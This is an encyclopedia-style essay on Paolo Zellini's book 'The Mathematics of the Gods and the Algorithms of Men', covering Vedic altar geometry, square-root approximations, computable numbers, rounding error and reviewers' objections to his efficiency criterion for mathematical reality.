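# Paolo Zellini's "The Mathematics of the Gods and the Algorithms of Men"

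## The book, its author and its question

*The Mathematics of the Gods and the Algorithms of Men* (2020) by Paolo Zellini is about whether numbers exist, and in what sense. Zellini, an Italian mathematician, begins with the ritual geometry of ancient India and with Greek philosophy, and works forward to the calculations that computers carry out today. He argues that a number is real to the extent that people can calculate it, and that the calculation must also be quick and accurate enough to be useful. The English subtitle is *A Cultural History*, but Zellini uses the history mostly as evidence for his philosophical thesis.

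### The author and the editions

Zellini was born in Trieste in 1946, earned his degree in mathematics in Rome and became professor of numerical analysis at the University of Rome Tor Vergata, according to the biography on the Italian bookseller laFeltrinelli's page for *The Mathematics of the Gods and the Algorithms of Men*. *Paolo Zellini*, a profile by the literary agency Uklitag, also lists professorships at Udine and Pisa. Numerical analysis is the study of algorithms that solve mathematical problems approximately with numbers. For example, an engineer usually cannot solve the equations for how far a bridge will bend exactly, so a numerical analyst designs a procedure that gets close enough.

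Zellini's publications listed in University of Rome Tor Vergata's *Zellini, Paolo* are mostly papers on matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, and on ways to use their structure to reduce the computation needed. Several papers from 1999 to 2004 apply such methods to training multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network. The phrase "low complexity", which here means requiring little computation, appears in three of the titles. Maurizio Codogno, who reviewed the book on Goodreads' *La matematica degli dèi e gli algoritmi degli uomini* (2016), remembered sitting in at university on lectures about algorithmic complexity by Zellini, then a young professor.

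Alongside this work he has written essays for a wider public. The best known is *A Brief History of Infinity*, which the novelist Italo Calvino admired and which was first published in Italian as *Breve storia dell'infinito* in 1980, according to Open Library. *Gnomon* (1999) and *Numero e logos* (2010) are about the idea of number. According to laFeltrinelli's biography, Zellini has named Elémire Zolla, an Italian scholar of mysticism, as his inspiration. The 2016 book combines both kinds of work.

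The Milan publisher Adelphi published the Italian original on 27 October 2016. It has 258 pages, according to the book-trade site Il Libraio (2016). A Romanian translation followed in 2018, and Siruela published a Spanish one in 2019. The bookseller Herder lists the Spanish edition at 196 pages (*La matemática de los dioses y los algoritmos de los hombres*, 2019). Simon Carnell and Erica Segre translated the book into English. Allen Lane published their translation in London on 27 February 2020. Pegasus Books published it in the United States on 5 May 2020, according to its distributor, Simon & Schuster (2020).

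### Two questions about numbers

Zellini opens his Introduction by asking, "Are numbers real entities?" (quoted in Publishers Weekly's *The Mathematics of the Gods and the Algorithms of Men*, 2020). He then asks whether, if numbers are real, they are all real in the same way.

Philosophers call the way a thing exists its ontological status. A mountain would still be there if everybody left, whereas a national border exists only because people drew it and keep to it. We can ask whether numbers are more like the mountain or the border. Zellini's second question allows that the answer may differ from number to number.

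The question is sensible because numbers come in very different kinds. The number 3 has an obvious connection to the world, since we can count three sheep in a field. An irrational number, which no fraction of whole numbers equals, has no connection of that sort. The square root of 2 is the length of the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1, yet nobody can get that length exactly by cutting the side into equal parts and counting them out, however small the parts.

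The continuum is the unbroken line of all real numbers, rational and irrational. Suppose someone could mark every fraction between 0 and 1 on a ruler. There would be another mark between any two, but irrational points such as half the square root of 2, about 0.7071, would still be unmarked. Zellini has continued to worry about whether anyone can know the continuum. In a review of his later book *Discreto e continuo*, Donghi (2022) reports his view that people effectively know only the discrete, meaning separate and countable things, and that they define and construct the continuum by calculating with these.

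In Il Libraio's synopsis of the Italian edition, the problem is the traditional one of whether numbers are invented by the mind or discovered. For example, 17 is prime, meaning that no two smaller whole numbers multiply to give it. People who believe in discovery think this was true before there were people, and that the first person to notice it found it as an explorer finds an island. Those who believe in invention think people made up the rules of counting and multiplying, and that 17 is prime because of those rules. Similarly, nobody decided that in chess a king and two knights cannot force checkmate against a lone king. This can surprise people, even though it follows from rules that people made up.

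Davison (2021), a theologian who reviewed the book for the Church Times, points out that "invention" can also mean discovery, as in the feast of the Invention of the Holy Cross, which commemorates the finding of the cross. He also recalls that the mathematician G. H. Hardy claimed in 1940 that most of his colleagues believed mathematics was discovered, a position known as Platonism, after Plato's eternal forms. In Davison's account, the view that mathematics is invented gained ground in the twentieth century, though perhaps more among philosophers than among working mathematicians. Zellini fits neither view very well. Like those who believe in invention, he accepts that people construct numbers, but he thinks that some constructions have a better claim to reality than others.

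### The view Zellini opposes

Many people regard mathematics as an abstract system of symbols and rules that mathematicians develop for its own sake and that, for reasons nobody has explained, fits the physical world. The ellipse is a common example. Greek geometers studied it as a slice through a cone, and some eighteen centuries later Johannes Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses.

Zellini thinks this picture gets the origins of mathematics wrong. In a passage that one Goodreads reader copied from the Italian, he writes that numbers, ratios and algorithms arose in opposition to the *ápeiron*, and denies that mathematics began as an abstract model of physical reality. *Ápeiron* is the Greek word for the unlimited, which included the infinitely small as well as the infinitely large. If a thing can be divided forever, it becomes hard to say what it finally consists of. Whole units,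 and fixed ratios between them, stop this division. On Zellini's account, ancient mathematicians were mainly trying to give the world's reality a foundation, and describing the world was a secondary aim.

The historian of mathematics Michael Barany explains the reversal with apples in The Spectator's *Let's leave philosophers to puzzle over the reality of numbers*. Most people would expect two apples to come first and the number two second. In the texts Zellini relies on, the number comes first and gives reality to whatever it counts, often through a god. Barany also notes that Zellini reaches this result by setting aside most of the counting people have done in history and concentrating on philosophical writings about divine and natural existence. This limits the claim considerably, because what may well hold for certain priests and philosophers need not have been true of a scribe adding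 up sacks of grain.

### The argument in four steps

Zellini starts with growth. Vedic priests had to enlarge an altar without changing its shape, and Greek mathematicians studied figures that grow this way. Both examples raise what Il Libraio describes as the book's other capital question, which is how a thing can grow and remain the same. A child who grows forty centimetres is still the same person, and a square that doubles in area is still a square because the ratios between its lines stay the same even though every length changes. As Barany reads Zellini, whatever stays stable through such changes becomes the basis for deciding what is real.

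Enlarging figures exactly also leads to irrational lengths, and mathematicians took a very long time to define irrational numbers without relying on drawings. The second step came in the nineteenth century, when Richard Dedekind and Georg Cantor, both working in Germany, defined them using only the rational numbers. Numbers that had begun as abstract tools now seemed as solid as anything in physics. Publishers Weekly says Zellini traces this change as far as the philosopher Bertrand Russell.

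The confidence lasted until early in the twentieth century, when mathematicians ran into what they call the crisis of the foundations, a period of paradoxes and disputes over what their subject rested on. In the third step of his argument, Zellini says the algorithm came out of this crisis as a new kind of abstraction. An algorithm is a procedure that leads from given data to a result in a finite number of fixed steps that a machine could carry out. For example, to add 47 and 38 in columns, one adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, which gives 85. None of these steps requires judgement. A Goodreads reader quotes a sentence from the English translation in which Zellini says that the concept of algorithm "would inherit the sense of mathematical reality". On this view, one shows that a number exists by giving a procedure that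 yields it.

Mann (2020), a mathematician who reviewed the book in Times Higher Education, asks whether something is a number if even an approximate value would take longer than the age of the universe to calculate. Computers also round numbers off, and the errors can ruin a result. Zellini, a numerical analyst, therefore adds a fourth step, the demand for efficiency, meaning that an algorithm must take few enough steps and keep its errors small enough for people to use it. Another reader on Goodreads quotes his claim that "algorithmic constructability and efficiency are both requisite when establishing an ontology of numbers", where an ontology is an account of what exists.

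The argument shifts from what people have believed about numbers, the subject of the chapters on altars and on Dedekind and Cantor, to what ought to count as real. The demand for efficiency is a proposal about the second question, and Zellini could be right about the history and still be wrong about that. Growth is supposed to connect the two, because altars grow under a rule, as do the numbers inside a long computation. Barany identifies growth as the thread running through the whole book.

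### How the chapters follow the argument

The published English titles of the nineteen chapters fit the four steps fairly well.

| Part of the argument | Chapters |
|---|---|
| The question | 1. Abstraction, existence and reality |
| Ancient growth of figures | 2. Mathematics of the gods; 3. Mathematical and philosophical formulas; 4. Growth and decrease, number and nature; 5. *Katà gnómonos phýsin*: the nature of the Gnomon; 6. *Dýnamis*: the capacity to produce; 7. Intermission: spiritual mechanics; 8. Zeno's paradoxes: the explanation of movement; 9. The paradoxes of plurality; 10. The limited and the limitless: incommensurability and algorithms |
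| Nineteenth-century definitions of number | 11. The reality of numbers: Cantor's fundamental sequences; 12. The reality of numbers: Dedekind's section; 13. Mathematics: a discovery or an invention? |
| The turn to algorithms | 14. From the continuum to the digital |
| The demand for efficiency | 15. The growth of numbers; 16. The growth of matrices; 17. The crisis of fundamentals and the growth of complexity: reality and efficiency; 18. Verum et factum; 19. Recursion and invariability |

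Some of the titles need explaining. A gnomon is a border that turns a figure into a larger one of the same shape, like the L of five dots that turns a square of four dots into a square of nine. "Dedekind's section" is usually called a Dedekind cut in English, and the "crisis of fundamentals" is the crisis of the foundations. *Verum et factum*, "the true and the made", alludes to the eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico, who held that people can fully know only what they have made themselves. The phrase suits Zellini because he ties existence to construction.

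The fit is loosest towards the end. Zellini puts the foundational crisis in chapter 17, after two chapters on growth in computation, although the crisis came before the computer. Barany reports that the book's conclusion refers to populations, economics and nuclear fission. Ten of the nineteen chapters come before Cantor.

### The two halves of the title

Reviewers have read the title in two ways. Barany thinks it refers to two bodies of material. The mathematics of the gods is what Zellini finds in old texts where numbers bring things into being, and the algorithms of men include the modern debates over the definition of number and the theory of computing that followed. Davison thinks the title refers to two philosophies. In this reading, the gods' mathematics consists of eternal truths to be discovered, and human mathematics is whatever people can work out in a finite number of steps from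 a starting point they may have chosen arbitrarily.

Neither contrast in the title is as sharp as it sounds. The heading of chapter 10 pairs algorithms with the ancient problem of incommensurability. Matteo Pasquinelli, in e-flux's *Three Thousand Years of Algorithmic Rituals*, credits Zellini with discovering that the Agnicayana, the Vedic ritual of building an altar to the fire god Agni, served to transmit techniques of geometric approximation, which means the priests had algorithms too. Modern mathematicians could also describe themselves as godlike. In 1888 Dedekind wrote to his fellow mathematician Heinrich Weber that we are of divine race and have the power to create. Donghi cites this remark in connection with *Discreto e continuo*, and the blurb on Herder's page for the Spanish edition presents it as Zellini's starting point.

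## From altar geometry to algorithms

### Enlarging the altar

The rules for enlarging Agni's altar come from the Shulba Sutras, or "rules of the cord", a group of short Sanskrit manuals for priests who laid out altars with ropes and stakes. The oldest may date from between 800 and 500 BCE, according to Plofker in *Mathematical Thought in Vedic India*. The usual altar was shaped like a bird and covered 7½ square purushas. A purusha was the height of a man with his arms raised. Staal (1999) explains in *Greek and Vedic Geometry* that the man was the patron of the ritual, so a taller patron got a larger altar.

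With each new construction the altar had to grow by one square purusha. *Enlargement of Fire-Altar from 7½ Sq. Puruṣas to 101½ Sq. Purusas*, an English translation of the rules of Baudhayana with a commentary, gives 8½ for the second altar, 9½ for the third and 101½ for the last. Adding a row of bricks at one end would have changed the bird's shape, so Baudhayana enlarged the unit of measurement instead. The priest divided the extra area into fifteen equal parts and added two of them to each of the old altar's 7½ square purushas, which used up all fifteen. The side of a square with this larger area became the new purusha, and the priest laid out the same bird with it.

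For the second altar, each old square purusha becomes 1 + 2/15, or about 1.133. A square with that area has a side of about 1.065, so the area grows by 13 per cent while the lengths grow by only 6.5 per cent. In any figure, multiplying every length by s multiplies the area by s². A brick measuring a by b, for example, becomes a brick measuring sa by sb, so its area goes from ab to s²ab, and the same holds for every brick in the altar. Multiplying the area by k therefore requires multiplying the lengths by the square root of k. The last altar has about 13.5 times the area of the first, and its sides are about 3.7 times as long. The *Satapatha-Brahmana*, an early commentary on the rituals, gives a similar ratio of fourteen for the ground on which the altar stood.

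Priests used the same method to make altars smaller. A sacrifice to the god Indra needed an altar of 324 square paces, a third of the area of the Great Altar. In the rule Plofker translates, the priest keeps the Great Altar's measurements but replaces the pace with the side of a square whose area is a third of a square pace. How closely anyone followed these instructions is uncertain. Plofker mentions one excavated bird altar from the second century BCE whose dimensions differ markedly from those in the manuals.

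In a similar Greek story, the oracle at Delos told people during a plague to double a cube-shaped altar. As Staal notes, doubling the sides does not work because it makes the area four times as large and the volume eight times. For a solid the rule is s³ = k, so the sides must grow by a factor of the cube root of 2, about 1.26. In India the area mattered, though Mann describes that problem, too, as one of doubling an altar's volume.

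### Calculating the square root of 2

Doubling a square with a rope is easy, because the square's diagonal is the side of another square with twice the area. The Shulba Sutras call this diagonal the "doubler". Writing its length as a number is much harder, because the diagonal of a square with side 1 has an irrational length. Suppose a fraction p/q, in lowest terms, had the square 2. Then p² = 2q², so p² is even and p must be even, say p = 2r. That gives 4r² = 2q², or q² = 2r², so q is even too, which contradicts the assumption that p/q is in lowest terms.

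Fractions can still come as close to the square root of 2 as we like. One rule for finding them replaces p/q with (p + 2q)/(p + q). Starting from 1/1, we get 3/2, 7/5, then 17/12. The rule works because (p + 2q)² − 2(p + q)² = −(p² − 2q²). For 1/1, p² − 2q² is −1, and each step only changes its sign. The square of each fraction therefore differs from 2 by exactly 1/q², which approaches 0 as q grows.

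A faster rule comes from enlarging a square. Suppose a square has side x and an area less than 2. Adding a strip of width e along two neighbouring sides increases the area by 2xe, plus e² for the small square at the corner. If we ignore the corner, the area reaches 2 when e = (2 − x²)/(2x). Starting from x = 1, the strip is 1/2 wide and the new side is 3/2. The new area is 9/4, which is too large by 1/4, the area of the corner we ignored. The next step therefore removes a strip of width 1/12, leaving a side of 17/12, and the one after removes 1/408, leaving 577/408.

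| Fraction | Decimal value | Steps by the slow rule | Steps by the fast rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | 1.000000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/2 | 1.500000 | 1 | 1 |
| 7/5 | 1.400000 | 2 | |
| 17/12 | 1.416667 | 3 | 2 |
| 41/29 | 1.413793 | 4 | |
| 99/70 | 1.414286 | 5 | |
| 239/169 | 1.414201 | 6 | |
| 577/408 | 1.414216 | 7 | 3 |

The square root of 2 is 1.414214 to six decimal places. For a square field with sides one kilometre long, 577/408 gives the diagonal with an error of about two millimetres.

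Mathematicians now call the fast rule Newton's method. The 2x in it is the rate at which a square's area increases as its side increases, a basic result in differential calculus. According to Mann, Zellini connects the enlarging of altars with calculus in this way.

In his Introduction, Zellini says that the faster the fractions p/q approach an irrational number, the faster p and q grow. This is true for each step, since the fast rule goes from 17/12 to 577/408 in one step, while the slow rule takes four to reach the same fraction. But it is not true for a given accuracy. The error of every fraction in the table after the first is roughly 1/(2.8q²), so the desired accuracy determines the size of q, whichever rule is used.

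A slow method can even need larger numbers. Suppose we start with the interval from 1 to 2, which contains the square root of 2, and repeatedly halve it, each time keeping the half that contains the root. To guarantee the accuracy of 577/408, we have to do this nineteen times, and by then one end of the interval is a fraction with the denominator 524,288.

### The dispute over ritual origins

The Shulba Sutras give a numerical value for the doubler as well as its construction. The rule is to increase the side by its third, and by a quarter of that third less a thirty-fourth part of the quarter. For a side of 1, this gives 1 + 1/3 + 1/12 − 1/408 = 577/408. Katyayana's version adds that the result is approximate.

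The first three terms come to 17/12, and the last is the correction that the fast rule makes to 17/12. The slow rule also produces 577/408, so the value alone doesn't show how the priests found it. They certainly had the L-shaped border that the fast rule depends on, since they used one to turn rectangles into squares. But Plofker says that modern scholars have proposed many ingenious derivations and that the texts do not explicitly confirm any of them. Researchers studying prehistoric stone circles have had the same problem. *The Geometer and the Archaeoastronomers* (Knorr 1985) discusses I. O. Angell, who found simpler plans that fitted the stones as well as the elaborate ones other researchers had proposed, and who concluded that nobody could be certain which procedures the builders had followed.

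The mathematician Abraham Seidenberg thought that geometry began in ritual. In Plofker's summary, Seidenberg reconstructed a prehistoric tradition in which people thought of the sky as a circle and the earth as a square, and represented them in their ceremonies. B. L. van der Waerden, a mathematician and historian of mathematics, supported him, and Staal defends a version of the thesis. Their best evidence is that Greeks and Indians used the same construction to turn a rectangle into a square of equal area, and that both thought exact altars mattered to the gods. Staal considers the construction too specific for two peoples to have invented it separately. He rules out Babylonia as the common source because mathematicians there relied on calculation instead of geometrical construction. He suggests that speakers of Indo-European languages carried their rituals and the accompanying geometry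 from the region of the Oxus river in Central Asia.

The languages are good evidence that people moved, but they do not show that they brought geometry with them. Historians have changed their minds about common sources before. Høyrup recalls that until about 1970 they accepted Otto Neugebauer's thesis that part of Greek geometry was a translation of Babylonian algebra.

Bhattacharya (2019), in *The Origin of Geometry in India*, credits masons and carpenters. He points out that the cities of the Indus Valley had measuring scales and well-made burnt bricks by about 2500 BCE, roughly a thousand years before his date for the arrival of the Vedic people. Many of the bricks had sides in the proportion 4:2:1, which is convenient for building walls. The Vedic people lived in houses of clay and wood, so it is odd that their altars needed fired bricks, and Bhattacharya thinks the custom may have come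 from the older cities. This makes a practical origin plausible, but the bricks and scales don't establish that anyone had a rule for the square root of 2.

Plofker leaves open whether ritual produced the geometry or priests put existing geometry to religious use, and no text from the period records which happened. The Indian case may also be a poor guide to other places. Keller (2008), in *La géométrie du sacrifice en Inde védique*, says that the Shulba Sutras are the only ancient mathematical texts whose stated purpose is exclusively ritual. Damerow writes in *The Impact of Notation Systems* that Babylonian geometry reflects the work of surveyors, and he concludes that there was no single path to geometry.

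Mesopotamian scribes were nevertheless good at square roots. *Indian Roots of Pythagorean Theorem* describes the clay tablet YBC 7289, which is many centuries older than the Shulba Sutras and shows a square with its diagonals and an accurate value for the square root of 2. Knorr also calculates that a scribe using a standard formula would have got 11;33,38 for the square root of 133⅓ in the scribes' base-60 notation, or about 11.5606. One step of the fast rule, starting from 11, gives the same number.

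It is hard to infer a shared ritual origin from a shared method of calculation, because people who try to enlarge a square by adding strips will find the fast rule whether they are building an altar or measuring a field. Stating the rule in modern algebra also makes the ancient versions look more alike than they may have seemed to the people who used them.

Zellini leans toward Seidenberg's view. In *Discreto e continuo*, Donghi quotes him as saying that the mathematics we know came from a knowledge steeped in ritual and metaphysics, as well as in a scientific spirit. But Zellini's argument about what makes a number real does not depend on a single prehistoric source. If Seidenberg were wrong, Zellini would lose only the claim that mathematics in general began with ritual altar building. Some priests would still have enlarged altars by rule, and some of them would still have thought this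 restored the creator god's broken body.

### From lengths to numbers

The history has a second gap, between the ancient calculations and the modern idea of number. Greek geometers knew that the side and diagonal of a square have no common measure, but they treated the diagonal as a length and did not conclude that there was an irrational number. In *The Impact of Modern Mathematics on Ancient Mathematics*, Knorr (2001) gives three examples of modern ideas that historians have wrongly read into Greek geometry: the discovery of irrational "numbers", a crisis of foundations, and the problem of constructibility. Zellini's subject includes all three, so Knorr's warning applies to him as well.

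Cantor and Dedekind each published a definition in 1872 that turned the lengths into numbers. Cantor used what he called fundamental sequences, sequences of fractions that eventually stay as close together as we like. The slow rule produces one. From 99/70 onwards, for instance, no two of its fractions differ by more than a ten-thousandth. We can check this by comparing the fractions with each other, without knowing beforehand that they approach anything. Cantor let the sequence itself define a number. Two sequences define the same number if the difference between them shrinks to zero, so the slow and fast rules both define the square root of 2.

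Dedekind divided all the fractions into two classes. For the square root of 2, the upper class contains every positive fraction whose square is more than 2, and the lower class contains the rest. The lower class has no largest member and the upper class has no smallest, because there is always another fraction closer to the gap between the classes. Dedekind assigned a new number to each gap of this kind.

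Either definition lets us do arithmetic without a drawing. To multiply the square root of 2 by itself in Cantor's way, we square each term of the sequence, which gives 1, 9/4, 49/25, 289/144 and so on. These fractions approach 2. Donghi remarks that Aristotle tied continuity to one thing coming after another, as in time, and that Bernard Bolzano, Dedekind and Cantor made it independent of time.

Both definitions treat an infinite collection of fractions as a single finished thing. Around 1900 mathematicians did this without much worry, and many assumed that any clear condition defines a set. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a counterexample, the condition that a set is not a member of itself. If the set of all sets that meet this condition is a member of itself, then by definition it is not, and if it is not, then it is.

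The doubt was about whether mathematicians could speak freely of all sets of fractions, including those that nobody could describe. The square root of 2 itself gave no reason for doubt, because we can square any fraction and see which of Dedekind's classes it belongs to. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo proposed axioms that restrict which sets exist. Most mathematicians still use a later version of them, and Cantor's and Dedekind's definitions work within it.

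So the crisis did not force anyone to base numbers on algorithms. Zellini can fairly reply that the axioms are not guaranteed to be consistent. David Hilbert hoped to prove that mathematics was free of contradictions, but in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system containing ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Most mathematicians still decided to work without that guarantee, and turning to algorithms was one of several responses.

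### Numbers that have algorithms

The French mathematician Émile Borel proposed a stricter test in 1912. He counted a number as calculable if, for any whole number n, we can obtain a fraction that differs from it by at most 1/n. The method must be unambiguous, and each calculation must finish. Borel deliberately ignored how long it would take, whereas Zellini also demands efficiency.

The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer was more concerned with proofs. He held that a mathematical object exists only if someone can construct it, a position now known as constructivism. A proof that its absence would lead to a contradiction is not enough. For example, most mathematicians accept the following proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Let c be the square root of 2 raised to the power of the square root of 2. If c is rational, it is already an example. If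 c is irrational, raising it to the power of the square root of 2 gives 2, which is rational. Brouwer would have rejected this proof because it does not show which pair of numbers works. He would have accepted the square root of 2 raised to the power log₂ 9, which gives 3. Brouwer's constructions took place in the mind and did not always have to follow a fixed rule, so they were not simply algorithms.

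Alan Turing supplied the exact definition of an algorithm that Borel had lacked. In 1936 he described an imaginary machine with a long tape and a finite table of instructions. The machine reads one symbol at a time, and the table determines what it writes and which way it moves. A number is computable if some such machine can keep writing its digits for ever. π is computable, and so is the square root of 2, since a machine could follow either of the rules above.

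There are far fewer computable numbers than real numbers. Any algorithm is a finite text in some fixed alphabet, so we can list all possible texts by length, and alphabetically within each length. Most of them are nonsense, but after we cross those out, the list still includes an algorithm for every computable number.

Cantor had already shown that no list can contain all the real numbers, even those between 0 and 1. Suppose someone claims to have a complete list. We construct a new decimal by writing 6 in its first place if the first number on the list has a 5 there, and 5 otherwise. We do the same for the second place of the second number, the third place of the third, and so on. The new decimal differs from every number on the list in at least one place, so the list was not complete.

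We can apply this trick to the list of computable numbers to define a new number, but Turing explained why we cannot compute it. To find its hundredth digit, we need to know which algorithm comes hundredth after the crossing out, and he proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a given machine will keep producing digits.

Most real numbers have no algorithm, in the exact sense that a number picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being computable. To show this, we can list the computable numbers and cover the first with an interval of length 1/2000, then each later number with an interval half as long as the one before. Together these intervals cover every computable number, yet their total length is at most 1/1000. We could make the total as small as we liked by starting with a shorter interval.

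If a number needs an algorithm to exist, then almost none of the points on the continuum exist. A strict constructivist would say that nothing is missing, because those points were never there. Zellini does not seem willing to go that far. Donghi reports that in *Discreto e continuo* Zellini still treats the continuum as indispensable to thought. That is reasonable as a claim about mathematical practice, but it means he needs a line most of whose points would not be real by his own standard for numbers.

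## Efficient calculation, error and machine intelligence

Turing's definition of computable numbers excludes almost all real numbers, but Zellini considers it still too broad. Turing's machine has an unlimited tape and no time limit, so a number counts as computable even if the machine needs a billion years to write the first decimal place.

In his Introduction, Zellini says that the study of computation split into two fields after the 1930s. One is the abstract theory of computation, which studies what a machine could compute in principle. The other is large-scale numerical calculation, which uses actual machines to solve problems in science and engineering. In this second field, Zellini says, a mathematical entity counts as real only if people can think of it as an efficient algorithm.

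Numerical analysts have practical reasons for being stricter than Turing. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if the computer finishes it next week. *Cálculo Numérico*, a set of Spanish university notes, defines the subject's aim as solving problems to any desired precision, with efficient algorithms and an estimate of the error. The notes add that a computer sets aside a fixed amount of memory for each number, which limits precision. Zellini works on these matters, and laFeltrinelli's biography lists a 2013 book on complexity and fast algorithms in numerical calculation that he wrote with Daniele Bertaccini and Carmine Di Fiore.

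### The growth of numbers

Zellini uses the phrase "growth of numbers" for how fast numbers become larger during a calculation, which affects how much work the calculation takes and how accurate it is. We can see this growth by solving 3x + 2y = 16 and 5x + 7y = 45. To get rid of x without fractions, we multiply the first equation by 5 and the second by 3, which gives 15x + 10y = 80 and 15x + 21y = 135. Subtracting the first from the second leaves 11y = 55, so y is 5 and x is 2.

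The coefficients began with one digit and grew to two. With three equations, we would repeat the procedure on the two-digit coefficients and could get four digits. Every further round can double the length again. Thirty equations take twenty-nine rounds and only about 18,000 multiplications, but by the end the numbers can have hundreds of millions of digits. Counting only the steps would make the method seem fast.

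One common remedy is to divide all the new coefficients, in each round from the second onwards, by a factor that they share and that we know in advance. If the original numbers all have one digit, then no coefficient has more than 51 digits. The other common remedy is to let the computer round every number to a fixed length, usually about sixteen digits. This keeps the work small but makes most of the results slightly wrong. The difference between an exact number and the rounded number that the computer stores is the rounding error.

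### How a small error becomes a large one

Most rounding errors are harmless. They become dangerous when later steps multiply them. Numerical analysts often teach this with a series of areas. Let I(n) be the area under the curve xⁿeˣ⁻¹ between x = 0 and x = 1, where e is about 2.71828. The first area, I(0), is 1 − 1/e. A rule from calculus called integration by parts then gives each area from the one before:

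I(n) = 1 − n·I(n−1)

The exact value of I(0) has infinitely many decimal places. Rounded to six, it is 0.632121, which is too large by about 0.00000044. Here is what happens when we put this value into the formula and continue for ten steps.

| n | Calculated from 0.632121 | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.632121 | 0.632121 | 0.00000044 |
| 2 | 0.264242 | 0.264241 | 0.00000088 |
| 4 | 0.170904 | 0.170893 | 0.000011 |
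| 6 | 0.127120 | 0.126802 | 0.00032 |
| 8 | 0.118720 | 0.100932 | 0.018 |
| 9 | −0.068480 | 0.091612 | −0.16 |
| 10 | 1.684800 | 0.083877 | 1.6 |

The result for n = 9 is negative, which is impossible because the whole curve lies above the axis. The result for n = 10 is about twenty times too large. Yet we rounded only once, at the beginning, and did all the later arithmetic exactly.

To see why, suppose our value for I(n−1) is too large by d. The formula then gives 1 − n·(I(n−1) + d), which is I(n) − nd. Each step therefore multiplies the error by n and reverses its sign. After ten steps the original error has grown by a factor of 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 10, or 3,628,800. Extra digits don't help for long, because the factor grows quickly. A computer that keeps sixteen digits gets meaningless results from about the eighteenth step.

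The same formula works well backwards. Rearranged as I(n−1) = (1 − I(n))/n, it divides the error by n at each step. We can even start with a bad guess, such as I(15) = 0, when the true value is about 0.059. After five steps we get 0.0838772 for I(10), and the true value is 0.0838771. The five steps divided the error by 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11, or 360,360.

### Does efficiency belong to numbers?

I(10) is the same number whichever way we calculate it. The forward method fails and the backward method succeeds because of how the methods work, so it seems to be a mistake to conclude anything from this about whether the number exists.

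The objection is even clearer for the number of steps. A determinant is a number calculated from a square matrix, and it shows whether the corresponding equations have exactly one solution. For a matrix with thirty rows, the textbook definition requires adding about 2.65 × 10³² products. A computer calculating a billion products a second would need about 600,000 times the age of the universe. Elimination, the method I used above for two equations, gives the same determinant in a fraction of a second.

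If the determinant is 17, nobody would say that this number is real only when we calculate it by elimination rather than from the definition.

Zellini's best reply is to judge a number by the fastest algorithm that could produce it, instead of the one somebody happens to use. Efficiency then depends on the number alone. In 1965 the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that some numbers are slow in this sense. For any time limit on writing the first n digits, provided a machine can compute the limit, there are computable numbers whose digits no algorithm can produce within it.

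This answers the charge that Zellini has confused numbers with procedures, but it doesn't show that slow numbers are unreal. A number can be real even if its digits take too long to compute. The theorem also concerns an endless series of digits, whereas an engineer may want only ten. For any number, some very short program prints the first ten digits, because the program can contain them, but we may not know which program it is.

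Zellini could therefore say that whether a number is real depends on whether people know an efficient algorithm for calculating it. But then a number could become real when somebody discovered a faster way to calculate it, which is a strange thing to say about a number, even if it would be ordinary to say about a tool.

### Several kinds of number

Reviewers have generally taken Zellini to mean that only the numbers people can calculate are fully real. His statement that constructability and efficiency are both "requisite" supports this reading. But in the Introduction he says that there are several kinds of number, and that they are real for different reasons.

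The numbers inside a computer are a good argument for this, since they do not obey all the usual rules of arithmetic. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds the result, 1.004, to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 again changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. The order of addition therefore affects the result, which never happens with fractions or real numbers. The stored numbers also exist in an unusually literal sense, as physical patterns in the machine's memory.

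The permissive view is easier to defend, but it makes the demand for efficiency much less important. If numbers can be real for different reasons, a number that nobody can calculate might be real because Zermelo's axioms imply that it exists. Most mathematicians could accept that. The strict view would exclude such a number, but it is open to the objections about slow methods and unclimbed mountains. The fairest way to reconcile Zellini's statements is to apply the demand for efficiency only to large-scale calculation, as the Introduction does.

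Donghi notes that in *Discreto e continuo* Zellini quotes a remark by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that the technology of every age reflects its thought. A critic could use this against Zellini by arguing that people who depend on computers may come to see efficient algorithms as the mark of reality for much the same reason that altar builders saw exact proportions that way. The criterion would then reflect the thought of the twentieth century more than the nature of numbers.

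### Mann's mathematical objections

Mann points out that Zellini concentrates on computation that arises in traditional applied modelling, and that not all calculations involve rounding. For example, a computer can test whether 8,633 is prime by dividing it by one whole number after another and checking the remainders. It finds that 8,633 is 89 × 97 without rounding anything.

The numerical analyst Nick Trefethen limits his field to the problems of continuous mathematics, which involve real or complex numbers. Rounding is a constant concern there, but Trefethen calls the field an unusual corner of mathematics and says he feels disconnected from today's mathematicians. Zellini works in the same field, so what seems essential to him may not to someone who studies prime numbers.

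Still, Mann's point affects only half of the efficiency criterion, because exact calculations can also take too long. Dividing by one whole number after another is a practical way to test whether 8,633 is prime, but it would take far too long for a typical number with three hundred digits, so mathematicians have had to invent much faster tests. The growth of numbers can also be worse in exact calculation, because the computer cannot shorten them.

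Mann also asks what sort of existence the Monster group has, since the people who study it regard it as a real entity. A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in succession has the same effect as a single operation in the set. One example is the set of 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The Monster has about 8 × 10⁵³ operations and is the largest of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which do not belong to any of the regular families of finite simple groups.

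Zellini could say that his thesis is about numbers and that the Monster is not a number, but this would be a retreat, because the Introduction refers to mathematical entities in general. He could instead say that the Monster is finite and that Robert Griess constructed it in 1980. This would satisfy many constructivists, but it does not address efficiency.

The history of the Monster group suggests that efficiency is the wrong test of whether a mathematical object is real. Mathematicians had worked out how many operations the group must have before Griess proved that it existed. For decades afterwards, combining two arbitrary operations was very slow, until Martin Seysen published an algorithm in 2022 that does it in a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer. Specialists welcomed the faster method, but it gave them no new reason to believe in the group. Their belief shows that mathematicians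 recognise a kind of reality that has little to do with speed, though it doesn't prove that the Monster is real in any deep philosophical sense.

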